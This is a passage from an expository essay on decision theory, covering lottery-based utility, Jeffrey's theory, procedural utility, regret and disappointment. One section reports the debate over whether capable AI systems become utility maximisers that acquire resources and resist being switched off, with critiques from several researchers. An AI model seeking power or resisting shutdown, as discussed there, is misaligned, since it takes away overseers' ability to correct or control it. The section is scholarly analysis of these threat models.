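Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how much better one outcome is than another. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

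This assumes that Amsterdam is the same outcome however she comes to be there. Suppose she would mind ending up in Amsterdam after turning down a certain trip to Bangkok. The losing prize is then a separate outcome with some utility a, and her answer shows only that

u(Bangkok) = 0.75 + 0.25·a.

If a is −1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.5. To find a, we would need further choices in which the same regret arises with different prizes, and we would have to assume that nothing else about the outcomes changes between choices.

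Splitting outcomes weakens predictions for a similar reason. With four prizes and no splitting, the theorist can choose only two utilities freely once she has fixed the zero and the unit, and these have to fit all six choices between pairs of prizes and every choice between lotteries. If she splits each prize according to which other prize the agent turned down, she has twelve outcomes and ten free utilities. She can then fit any set of answers to the six choices, so she can't predict the sixth from the other five. Broome's limit on splitting would reduce the number of outcomes, and a formula that calculates from the prizes how much regret lowers utility would reduce the number of free utilities. Her predictions would then depend on which restriction she added.

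### Valuing propositions

Jeffrey published a version of expected utility theory in 1965 that has no need of impossible acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker soon proved a theorem for it. The theory ranks propositions, such as "I go for a swim with friends". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and there are no separate lists of states and outcomes. If A can come true in several mutually exclusive ways A₁, …, Aₙ, then

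U(A) = P(A₁ given A)·U(A₁) + … + P(Aₙ given A)·U(Aₙ).

In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) gives the example of a swimmer who may get cramp. If the chance of cramp is one in ten, and a swim is worth −20 with cramp and 10 without, the swim is worth 7. The outcome of swimming and getting cramp can be divided further, according to whether the swimmer drowns. In Bolker's version of the theory, this division never ends, so every utility depends partly on the agent's beliefs.

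In Jeffrey's theory, two propositions joined with "or" keep the probabilities that the agent already gives them. Savage's agent has to consider any outcome in any state, so she must rank even a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although coin tosses don't affect the weather. Jeffrey's agent can ignore such gambles. She can rank "I gamble with a sure million on offer, and the card is red", because this could be true. But an act that leads to N on red and P on black corresponds to a contradiction, which the theory leaves out of the ranking.

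Two axioms, averaging and impartiality, largely take the place of independence and Savage's conditions. Under averaging, if A and B cannot both be true, "A or B" ranks between them, or level with them if they are equally good. This is much weaker than independence and doesn't directly conflict with the Allais choices. Impartiality concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is better, and no two of them can be true together. If the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", she must think A and B equally likely, since otherwise one disjunction would offer a better chance of C. Under impartiality, the test must give the same result whichever proposition, better or worse than A and B, takes the place of C. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome agrees that one can explain it only by presupposing some expected utility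 theory, but thinks Savage's corresponding axiom has the same problem.

The price is that preferences no longer determine probabilities. Set the scale so that a proposition that is bound to be true has a utility of 0. We can then replace P and U with

P′(A) = P(A)·(1 + c·U(A)) and U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + c·U(A))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c·U(A) above zero for every A, and the ranking of propositions will be the same. Take someone who cares about tomorrow's weather, and let c be 0.5:

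| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Rain | 0.6 | −1 | 0.3 | −2 |

On the first account, she thinks rain is more likely than not and minds it moderately, while on the second she thinks it unlikely and minds it more. An observer who knew all her preferences could not tell which account was right.

Bolker and Jeffrey explained that their theory has this problem and Savage's does not because Savage starts with more information. His agent also has preferences over gambles that could never take place, and these fix her probabilities. Economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, and Steele and Stefánsson suggest this may be because many economists accept only preferences as evidence of beliefs. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right on this point, since reasonable conditions on preferences shouldn't settle exactly what someone believes.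 Those who want unique probabilities can add conditions on the agent's beliefs, as Joyce suggests, or let her rank conditional propositions, as Bradley does. The probabilities are also unique if her utilities have no upper or lower limit, but Broome finds it unclear what such preferences would be like.

The theory has another weakness as a guide to action. Suppose you and your twin must separately decide whether to act nice or nasty. You get 5 if you both act nice, 1 if you both act nasty, 7 if only you are nasty and 0 if only you are nice. You care about nothing else, and you think so much alike that there is a 90% chance she will do whatever you do. Jeffrey's formula gives 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 for acting nice and 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6 for acting nasty. But your choice has no influence on hers, and whatever she does, you get more by acting nasty. Most people conclude that using the formula to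 choose confuses evidence with causes. Broome replies that the formula still makes sense as a theory of value, since you would have reason to be pleased if you learned that you were going to act nice.

### Utility over whole histories

If an outcome can include how it came about and what else was on offer, we can keep adding detail until each outcome is a complete history of actions and events. An agent's preferences over lotteries of histories could still violate independence, but her behaviour alone can no longer show that she fails to maximise utility.

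Suppose an agent moves left or right three times, which gives eight possible histories. She goes left once and then right twice (LRR). Let her utility function u be 1 for LRR and 0 for the other seven histories. Each of her moves kept the highest utility within reach, so she maximised u. If she had moved differently, we could have assigned 1 to the resulting history instead.

This function covers only the path she took. If she had started by going right, she could only have reached histories worth 0, and u would not have favoured either direction after that. A slightly richer function removes this limitation. A complete rule for her behaviour gives a direction at the start, after each possible first move, and after each of the four possible pairs of moves. That makes seven instructions and 2⁷ = 128 possible rules. Choose any rule, and let the utility of a history be the number of moves in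 it that obey the rule. For the rule "go left first, and after that go in the opposite direction to your first move", the utilities are:

| History | LLL | LLR | LRL | LRR | RLL | RLR | RRL | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Wherever the agent is, she can reach a higher total by obeying the rule than by breaking it. The same construction works for the other 127 rules, however pointless they are. Every agent therefore maximises some utility function over histories, so saying that she does so doesn't rule out any behaviour.

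### The dispute over artificial agents

This result matters in a debate about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that we should expect very capable systems to look like expected utility maximisers. One of his examples is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start with $150 less. He thinks any process strong enough to produce such systems would remove waste that people can easily foresee. Many who accept this also expect such systems to acquire resources and resist being switched off.

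Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. Richard Ngo took up the point in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). If utility attaches to histories, the traveller may like going round in circles. If it attaches to states of the world at a single time, the trip is a waste, but a function restricted in this way cannot describe some sensible goals. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and a single state of the world may not show whether she succeeded. Ngo adds that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since it is now older and remembers the trip.

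Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that any behaviour fits some utility function, but thinks the preferences a system actually has are what matter. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to evening use only. The user now pays a dollar more than at first and cannot attend the classes. If the program prefers a good membership and a low price but weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to reform, and so do its makers. Grace expects reform to make the program pursue the same ordinary aims more efficiently, since it is unlikely to start valuing that exact series of purchases. She does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make the Allais choices.

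The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that there is any theorem of the kind the argument needs. The results that people cite, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, link axioms to utility functions and do not mention avoidable losses. Money-pump arguments do mention them, but rest on further assumptions. For instance, the holidaymaker who could not compare Rome with Tokyo might pass up Rome with $50 and end up with plain Rome. She can avoid this, without ever acting against a preference, by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Her choices then depend on what she turned down earlier, so Thornley's reply requires giving up separability. Conversely, *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* reports that an agent can usually satisfy Savage's axioms and still rank some act level with another that dominates it.

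Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, distinguishes preferences about future states, especially those long after a course of action ends, from preferences that may also depend on what happens along the way. He hopes an AI system could have the second kind of preference for "the humans will remain in control". A critic objected that histories are consequences too, and that whether a system can be switched off depends on what would happen if someone tried. The first point is correct if histories count as outcomes, but it affects only the name of Byrnes's distinction, and he agreed to change his wording.

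The argument resumed in 2025, after Byrnes suggested in "Foom and Doom" that Yudkowsky and others expect powerful AI, at least by default, to care only about the distant future. Commenters replied that Yudkowsky usually specifies what the agents in his examples care about, and that MIRI's papers define utility over whole histories. Byrnes was unconvinced but added a caveat. Both sides accepted that maximising utility implies nothing about behaviour until we say what the utility function may depend on. They disagreed more about whether preferences about anything other than the distant future would last. One commenter doubted that a system averse to committing murder itself would pass that aversion on to a successor it built. Byrnes answered that a system would pass on a desire for the world to keep a certain property continuously. Another commenter asked for a utility function with its trade-offs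 written out, and Byrnes accepted that he had not supplied one.

Yudkowsky's argument again rules out some behaviour if we restrict what utility may depend on. Restricting it to states excludes the traveller's trip as well as the thousand-year book. A looser restriction treats two histories as one outcome if they differ only in ways that no person, and no process that selects AI systems, would care about. A system that twitches in one random pattern then cannot be maximising utility by choosing that pattern over another. We could also allow any function but treat complicated ones as improbable, so that behaviour is evidence about a system's aims but never conclusive. To predict that a system will seek power, we must also assume that it cares a good deal about what the world is like after it has acted. These restrictions are claims about particular agents, and none follows from the axioms.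 In the example with three moves, suppose that utility may depend only on how many times the agent goes left. LRR, RLR and RRL are then a single outcome, and an agent that pays to exchange one for another wastes its money.

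## Valuing the process: fair chances, menus and the right to decide

A utility function over complete histories can fit any behaviour, so a theory of process must specify which features of a history matter and by how much. Economists have made specific proposals about the chances people had, the options they passed over, and who made the decision. Some change the rule for ranking options, while others change only what counts as an outcome.

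### One good, two people

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about a planner who chooses for a society. Suppose the planner and every member satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the planner agrees with the members whenever they all agree. Then she must rank options by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities.

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected with a case involving two people and one indivisible good. Having the good is worth 1 to either person and lacking it is worth 0. The planner can give it to Ann or toss a coin to decide who gets it.

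| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum is 1 + 0 = 1 if Ann gets the good, and ½ + ½ = 1 if the planner tosses a coin, so the two options are equally good on this measure. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

This preference breaks independence. The planner is indifferent between Ann's having the good and Bob's having it, so by independence she must stay indifferent when each is mixed, half and half, with Ann's having it. The first mixture just gives Ann the good, and the second is the coin toss. She should therefore be indifferent between these two, but she prefers the toss. Her preference also conflicts with the sure-thing principle, since the two rows of the table differ only under tails, where she is indifferent between the outcomes.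 Machina's mother, who tossed a coin for a treat, has the same preference. Diamond accepted the sure-thing principle for a person's choices about her own affairs, but thought that a society may also care about how it reaches its decisions.

A defender of Harsanyi can explain why we use lotteries without claiming that they are valuable in themselves. Lotteries stop officials from favouring their friends and keep losers from suspecting favouritism. But Diamond's planner would still toss the coin if everybody knew that she was impartial and the case would never come up again.

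### Weighing chances against results

Diamond's planner has no stake in the result, but Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, models someone who does. A man finds a ticket to the Super Bowl, and his brother loves football as much as he does. The man can go in secret and feel guilty, or tell his brother and toss a coin for the ticket. The toss would give them equal chances, but if the man loses, he will envy his brother.

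Let m be what the man gets and y what his brother gets. Saito starts from a formula that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 for choices without risk:

U(m, y) = m − α·max(y − m, 0) − β·max(m − y, 0)

Here α measures how much he minds having less than his brother, and β how much he minds having more. One can extend the formula to a lottery by averaging each brother's payoff and applying U to the averages, which tests whether their chances are equal. One can also apply U to each possible result and then average, which tests whether they end up equal. Saito takes a weighted average of the two:

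V = δ·U(E[m], E[y]) + (1 − δ)·E[U(m, y)]

The weight δ lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much he cares about equal chances relative to equal results.

Let the ticket be worth 1, with α = 1 and β = 0.6. If he keeps the ticket, both parts of the formula give 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If he tosses, each brother has an average payoff of ½, so the first part is 0.5. The possible results are worth 0.4 if he wins and −1 if he loses, so the second part is −0.3. With δ = 0.9, the toss is worth

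0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · (−0.3) = 0.42

and he tosses the coin. With δ = 0.5 it would be worth only 0.1, and he would keep the ticket. He switches at δ = 0.875.

In general, if he minds having less more than he minds having more, he is willing to toss when

δ ≥ (1 + α − β) / (α + β).

This threshold is high. If α is 2 instead of 1, δ has to be above 0.92, and if β is below ½, no value of δ is high enough. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, β also has to reach ½ before someone will split cash evenly, because each dollar he keeps widens the gap by two dollars. So the model predicts that only people who are willing to share cash equally will toss a coin for a ticket. It also predicts that hardly anyone will choose odds such as 70 to 30, because V changes at a constant rate between an even chance and certainty, which makes one of those two the best choice. An experimenter could check both predictions by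 giving the same people both tasks.

Saito shows that the model fits existing experiments on sharing chances. In one, Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni asked 60 people to choose between receiving a euro, donating it to the Red Cross, and letting an even gamble decide. A quarter of them chose the gamble. Like the mother's toss, this gamble cannot have a higher expected utility than both alternatives if outcomes record only who gets the euro. With only a euro at stake, though, some of them may have been undecided, and it is hard to believe that anyone would envy the Red Cross. The result is better evidence that people will share chances than that they do so for the reasons in the formula.

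Saito replaces independence with a weaker condition, which applies only to mixing with a sure outcome that gives everyone the same amount. The example of the brothers shows why. By the formula, keeping the ticket is exactly as good as a sure 0.4 for each of them. If we mix each of these options, half and half, with giving the brother the ticket, the first mixture is the coin toss, worth 0.42. In the second, the man averages 0.2 and his brother 0.7, and the formula gives −0.3. The chance that his brother gets the ticket makes up for the unfairness of keeping it, but the equal split had no unfairness to make up for. An equal payoff cannot offset anyone's advantage, so mixing with one does not change how the options rank.

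### What the impossibility results rule out

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, prove that no formula can both value fair chances and satisfy independence if outcomes record only who gets what. They use a very weak idea of fair chances, which requires only that there is some sacrifice I would not make for you when the results are certain, but would make when a coin toss might otherwise treat you much worse.

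Suppose I would rather take 8 and leave you 5 than have us get 7 each. Then a coin toss is added. On heads, I get 1,000 and you get nothing, and I must choose in advance between the same two divisions for tails. I might now choose 7 each, because you already bear the risk of getting nothing. The independence axiom rules out this switch, since the outcome on heads is the same whichever division I choose.

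Economists have often measured concern for fairness in games without chance, then used the resulting formula as a utility function for risky choices. Fudenberg and Levine show that five leading models, including Fehr and Schmidt's, cannot represent a preference for fair chances when extended this way.

Fudenberg and Levine have another result, about equal outcomes. Suppose you and I may each win a prize on the toss of a coin, and I would rather we won or lost together than that only one of us won. Whether I want to bet on heads then depends on which side you win on. They prove that transitive preferences cannot combine wanting to win or lose together, ranking my own gambles without regard to when you win, and not caring which side of the coin is which. Someone who cares whether everyone ends up equal therefore cannot manage her own risks separately. To judge an investment, she must consider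 both its returns and whether her neighbours will be rich or poor when it pays.

Someone can still care about both equal chances and equal results. Fudenberg and Levine construct the same kind of weighted average as Saito. With δ = 0.9, a coin toss that gives both brothers a ticket on heads and neither a ticket on tails is worth 0.5, compared with 0.42 for a toss that gives one of them a ticket. Both tosses give the brothers equal chances, but only the first guarantees equal results.

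### Tossing again

After the toss, the man with the ticket faces the same problem as Machina's mother. If he wins and applies Saito's formula afresh, keeping the ticket is worth 0.4 and tossing again is worth 0.42, so he tosses again. If he loses, handing over the ticket is worth −1, so he has even more reason to toss again. To stop tossing, he has to give up separability and follow something like Machina's rule.

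We could instead keep independence and record the toss in the outcome, adding 0.72 to the utility of any result that comes from a fair toss. Winning is then worth 1.12 and losing −0.28, so the average is again 0.42. If we accept Bradley and Stefánsson's point that ignoring the result would take back the chances the man gave, he also has no reason to toss again.

But the addition cannot always be 0.72. If the draw had given him a 70% chance, we would have to add 0.43 to match Saito's formula, and if he had been certain to get the ticket, we would add nothing. So each outcome needs a label that gives the odds behind it, and the utility function needs a value for each label. Expected utility theory was supposed to keep the value of an outcome separate from its probability, but these labels combine the two. They also bring back acts nobody could perform, such as one that leads to "lost a fair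 toss" for certain.

### The last apple

A person's choice can also depend on what else she could have taken. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest offered a basket of fruit. She takes an apple if there are two, but declines if there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last one.

If x is having nothing, y is the first apple and z is the second, she chooses x from {x, y} but y from {x, y, z}. Like the guest who never takes the largest slice of cake, she stops choosing an option when another is removed from the menu, which violates contraction consistency (also called property α). No single ranking of x and y can explain both choices, because the first requires x to rank above y and the second requires the reverse.

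Sen's explanation relies on a distinction between two ways of describing an outcome. A culmination outcome is what the person ends up with, here an apple or no apple. A comprehensive outcome also includes how she came to have it, including the act of choosing and the menu she chose from. The guest ranks comprehensive outcomes:

taking an apple and leaving one ≻ taking nothing ≻ taking the last apple.

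She always picks the highest available outcome on this list. Economists often treat contraction consistency as a test of whether someone is maximising anything, but Sen argues that she fails it even though she is maximising.

In another of Sen's examples, it matters who chooses. At a garden party, you would be delighted if the host led you to the most comfortable chair, but you would not rush to take it yourself. Either way, you would end up in the same chair, with the same other chairs around you.

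Sen also accounts for the guest's choices by changing the rule. She could have a single ranking, with apples above nothing, but first exclude anything it would be rude to take. In the small basket this leaves only "nothing", and in the large one it leaves everything. The two descriptions predict the same choices from any basket. They differ in whether they treat good manners as part of what she wants or as a limit on how she gets it. We would have to ask her to find out which is right.

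Some changes of this kind don't show a concern with the process. Sen imagines that an acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. If he invites you to have tea or cocaine, you stay at home. Adding cocaine to the menu has made you turn down tea, which again violates contraction consistency. But you learn something about your host from the offer of cocaine. Savage's theory can deal with this by treating the host's character as an uncertain state of the world, without adding the menu to the outcome. Similarly, someone who leaves the last apple may suspect that the other guests passed it over because it was bruised.

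Like other ways of splitting outcomes, comprehensive outcomes weaken the theory's predictions, but how much depends on what they may include. Three options give four menus that offer a choice, three with two options and one with all three. Someone could choose from these menus in 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 = 24 ways. If she ranks the options from best to worst, only six of these patterns are possible. If we label every option with the whole menu it came from, all 24 are possible. Now suppose the options are two different apples and nothing, and we know that the guest likes apples and that her only concern about the menu is to avoid taking the last apple. Then she takes nothing when there is one apple and her favourite when there are two. Only two patterns remain, depending on which apple she likes better. The theory now predicts more than it did when we knew only that she had some ranking, because we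 have specified what she cares about.

### Procedural utility

People also care how others treat them when a decision affects them. Members of a university department may agree with a decision but still resent it because nobody consulted them. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, define procedural utility as the well-being that people get from living and acting under particular procedures, apart from the results. They trace it to three psychological needs, all met by a procedure that gives people a say: autonomy (directing one's own actions), relatedness (belonging and having the respect of others) and competence (feeling capable).

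Their main illustration is a 1993 study by Allan Lind and colleagues of litigants in real lawsuits who could accept an arbitrator's proposed award or go to trial. As an economist would expect, people were more likely to accept awards that were large relative to their claims. But whether they thought the procedure had been fair predicted acceptance much better. Frey and colleagues conclude that fair treatment is valuable in itself. The study is also consistent with litigants inferring from a careful hearing that the award is about right and that a trial would not improve on it. Fairness would then matter to them partly as evidence about the result.

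Frey and colleagues cite another survey, in which 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. They suggest that customers feel exploited and no longer treated as equals. The respondents may also have been judging the shopkeeper's intentions, which depend on what people believe about one another.

Frey and colleagues accept that a procedure people value can be described as part of the outcome, but they complain that economic models rarely include it. Their proposal is less radical than Diamond's because they measure utility by how people feel, and a feeling of self-respect can be part of an outcome just as the pleasure of a meal can. Diamond's planner can prefer the coin toss without thinking it will make either Ann or Bob feel better.

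Earlier theorists had disagreed about whether expected utility theory has room for the value of a process. Frey and Stutzer (2001), who set out to measure this value in *Beyond Bentham*, report that Harsanyi thought it incompatible with the theory, while Hammond denied that there was any such value beyond expected utility.

### Citizens and foreigners

The right to vote is difficult to value in itself because it also affects what governments do. If people are happier where they can vote on more issues, the reason may be better schools and lower taxes. Frey and Stutzer separate the effect of having the right from the effect of such policies by comparing Swiss citizens with foreigners who live in the same place. Both groups live with the results of local politics, but only citizens can vote.

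Switzerland suits this comparison because its 26 cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a vote on a law, public spending or a change to the constitution. Frey and Stutzer scored each canton's participation rights from 1 to 6 and divided the cantons into two groups at a score of 4. They measured utility with a survey of more than 6,000 residents, who rated their satisfaction with life on a ten-point scale between 1992 and 1994 and gave an average rating of 8.2.

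In cantons with weak participation rights, citizens were 0.55 points more satisfied than foreigners. In cantons with strong rights, they were 0.80 points more satisfied. Citizens may be happier for reasons such as language, income and family nearby, but if these reasons apply equally in both groups of cantons, they cancel when we subtract one gap from the other. The difference of 0.25 points is Frey and Stutzer's first estimate of what stronger rights are worth in themselves.

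The subtraction removes only what is the same everywhere. Frey and Stutzer admit that policy tends to favour nationals. If citizens with more power use it to favour themselves more, part of the 0.25 comes from results. Foreigners may also find it harder to settle in the cantons that vote most often, for reasons unrelated to voting. The 0.25 comes from raw averages, and Frey and Stutzer treat it as a starting point for a regression that also accounts for individual characteristics. Reverse causation is less of a worry because the law sets strict conditions for citizenship, so people cannot simply choose it for the satisfaction it brings.

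They also tested whether people value the right to vote or the act of voting. They again compared citizens with foreigners, this time using average turnout in 45 national ballots held in the same years. They conclude that having the right provides more procedural utility than using it. This seems plausible, since someone can enjoy having a say even in years when she doesn't vote.

Voting poses a well-known problem for theories that count only results. In a large electorate, one vote has almost no chance of changing who wins, and voting takes time, so a person who cares only about the result should not vote. Many people vote anyway. We can explain this by counting the satisfaction of doing one's duty as part of the outcome, but if we infer the size of that satisfaction only from the fact that people vote, the explanation predicts nothing new.

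Expected utility theory can count the right to vote as part of an outcome with almost no change to the theory, but this rarely affects which option a person prefers. A citizen of Zurich has the right whether or not she takes a new job in the city, so it adds the same amount to both options and doesn't help her decide between them. It can affect her choice only when she might gain or lose it, for example by moving abroad. We therefore can't learn how much she values it from her everyday decisions. This is a good reason to ask people how satisfied they are, but their answers measure well-being, and a person may want a vote more strongly than her own contentment would explain.

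### The price of keeping control

An experimenter can observe what people give up to make a decision themselves. In the experiment reported in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), one of two players, the principal, starts with the right to decide and may keep it or give it to the other player, the agent. Whoever ends up with the right chooses a project and how much effort to put in. More effort costs more and makes success more likely.

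The principal chooses the effort she would make herself and states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. The agent chooses an effort without knowing this minimum. If the agent's effort meets the minimum, the agent decides, and otherwise the principal does. She can't gain by overstating her minimum, because she may then keep control when she would rather have given it up.

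At her stated minimum, she is indifferent between the lottery she gets by keeping control and the one she gets by delegating. Suppose, for example, that success pays her 100 and failure nothing. If she keeps control, she pays 10 for a 60% chance of success, which leaves her with 50 on average. If she delegates, the agent bears the cost of effort, so if she is risk-neutral and cares only about money, she should accept any agent who offers at least a 50% chance. If she insists on 58%, she values an average of 50 with control as much as an average of 58 without it, so control is worth 8 to her.

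Because subjects may dislike risk, the experiment compares the lotteries by how much each subject values them rather than by their average payoffs. In the second part, the same people state the lowest sure payment they would accept in place of each lottery, with no decision rights involved. If they had cared only about payoffs in the first part, they should now value the two lotteries equally. Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority valued the lottery from delegating more. On average the difference was about 17%. People had thus passed up lotteries they valued more in order to keep the decision.

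This design addresses several rival explanations. Risk aversion should affect the price of a lottery in the second part as much as its appeal in the first. Fear that the agent will be lazy cannot explain the result either, since the right changes hands only if the agent's effort meets the principal's minimum. Concern for the agent's income is harder to exclude, so the experimenters attached the other player's payoffs to the lotteries in the second part as well. But the method still assumes that people value a lottery the same way in a game as when they price it on its own. Someone who misjudges the odds in the game, perhaps because she feels luckier when she is in charge, would appear to value control for its own sake.

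The result also leaves open what people like about being in control. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira reports experiments in France and Japan that separate three possible motives: independence from others, power, and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries put a significant value on keeping control, and of the three motives, only self-reliance had a significant effect. This counts against the idea that managers hold on to decisions mainly because they enjoy power, although people who seek positions of power may differ from the subjects.

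Expected utility theory can accommodate this preference by splitting each payoff according to who made the decision. The split causes fewer formal problems than a label such as "lost a fair toss". Any payoff can follow from my decision or from yours, and a coin could even settle which of us decides, so the combinations that Savage's theorem requires are mostly possible. But the split makes utilities harder to measure. If a prize has a different utility when I win it by my own decision than when you win it for me, an economist who infers my utilities from my own choices cannot simply apply them to decisions that someone else makes for me.

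## Caring about what would have happened: regret, disappointment and harm

A woman who backs a losing horse might have done better if she had backed the winner, or if her own horse had run faster. In decision theory, regret compares what she got with what another option would have yielded in the same state of the world. Disappointment compares it with what her own option might have yielded in a different state. Both make the value of an outcome depend on something that did not happen. They conflict with different parts of the standard theory because regret depends on the other options available, while disappointment depends only on the bet she chose.

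### Formulas for regret

David Bell and, working separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden added regret to expected utility theory in 1982. Loomes and Sugden start from how good each result would be for someone who simply received it, without having chosen. Let option A give a result worth aₛ in state s, and option B a result worth bₛ. If she chooses A over B and s occurs, her position is worth

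aₛ + R(aₛ − bₛ).

R is zero if the two results are equally good, negative (regret) if B would have been better, and positive or zero (rejoicing) if B would have been worse. She averages over the states, and prefers A to B exactly when

p₁·Q(a₁ − b₁) + … + pₙ·Q(aₙ − bₙ) > 0, where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

If Q is a straight line, this is expected utility again. Loomes and Sugden assume Q grows faster than the difference, so being 20 better off than she would have been counts for more than twice as much as being 10 better off.

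Bell used a similar formula. In one version, with results in money, choosing A over B is worth

aₛ + 1 − e^(−λ(aₛ − bₛ))

for some positive λ. The added term can never exceed 1 when A does better, but it falls without limit as A does worse, so regret outweighs rejoicing. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show that this formula yields both of the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's problems with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 if λ is at least 0.003. They assume that each lottery has its own draw. As the Allais tickets showed, regret cannot produce the pattern if a single draw settles both options.

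### Going round in a circle

Regret can also make preferences cyclical. Suppose a die decides what each of three options pays, in dollars, and let utility equal money:

| Option | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Let there be no rejoicing, and let regret over a shortfall of d dollars cost d²/20. A shortfall of 10 then costs 5, and a shortfall of 20 costs 20. If the agent chooses A over B, her three possible results are worth 0 − 5, 10 − 5 and 20, an average of 6.67. If she chooses B over A, they are worth 10, 20 and 0 − 20, an average of 3.33. She prefers A. The same numbers recur when she compares B with C and C with A, so

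A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

In each pair, she rejects the option that does slightly better in two cases but much worse in the third, because the large difference outweighs the two small ones combined.

All three options are the same lottery, with an equal chance of paying $0, $10 or $20. Someone who ranks options only by outcomes and probabilities must be indifferent between them. The regretful agent would still choose A over B if B paid a dollar more on every roll, even though B would then be the better lottery by any ordinary standard.

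She can also be exploited, but only if she treats each offer as though it were the last. In that case, if she holds B, she will pay a dollar to exchange it for A, another to exchange A for C, and a third to get B back. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extended their theory to choices among more than two options and showed that, under the extension, nobody can use such a money pump to bankrupt her. The die game suggests why. If she knows that all three options are available, and measures regret against the best one she gave up, each is worth 1.67 to her and she has no reason to pay for a swap.

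### Disappointment

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, adds a single number, β, to expected utility theory. Let V be the value of a lottery, meaning the utility of a sure outcome that the agent would find exactly as good. Prizes worth less than V disappoint her and prizes worth more please her. Take each disappointing prize, multiply its probability by the amount by which it falls short of V, and add up the results. Do the same for the amounts by which the pleasing prizes exceed V. Then V is the number for which

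(1 + β) · (total shortfall) = total excess.

If β is zero, V is the expected utility. If β is positive, she is averse to disappointment, and V is lower.

On the Allais tickets, with utilities of 0, 10 and 13 and with β = 3, the value of A₃ comes from

4 · 0.01 · V = 0.10 · (13 − V) + 0.89 · (10 − V),

which gives V = 9.90. A₄ is worth 10, A₁ is worth 0.35 and A₂ is worth 0.30, so the formula gives both of the common preferences. With these utilities β has to be above 2, which is a strong aversion, since a shortfall then counts more than three times as much as an equal excess.

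The value V appears on both sides of the equation, because one must know V to tell which prizes disappoint. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, suggest that this circularity may have limited the model's use, and give a formula that yields V directly. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, restate the theory in Savage's framework and connect it with a statistical method that penalises errors in one direction more than in the other.

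Gul's agent looks only at prizes and their probabilities. She values A, B and C in the die game equally, at 5 each if β = 3. Because each lottery has its own value, her preferences cannot form a cycle. But she violates independence, so she faces the same difficulties in decision trees as Ruth. She satisfies a weaker condition called betweenness, under which a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above both or below both. Disappointment therefore cannot explain why Machina's mother preferred a coin toss to giving the treat to either child.

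### Two guns

Doctors make a comparison similar to regret when they regard a death they caused as worse than a death they failed to prevent. Suppose a patient can have a standard treatment or a new one. Let y₀ be 1 if she would survive under the standard treatment and 0 if she would die, and let y₁ be the same for the new one. Statisticians call y₀ and y₁ her potential outcomes. Only one of them occurs, and a standard utility depends only on that one, while a counterfactual utility may depend on both. Several statisticians have proposed counterfactual utilities to express the maxim "first, do no harm".

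Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, test the idea on a player who must fire one of two guns at herself. The first has six chambers and the second has seven, with one bullet in each. She has the six-chamber gun and may switch. Saving her life by switching earns half a point, and killing her by switching costs a whole point. The two guns are independent, which gives four cases:

| Six-chamber gun | Seven-chamber gun | Probability | Value of switching |
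|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Dies | 1/42 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Lives | Dies | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is

0.5 · 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21,

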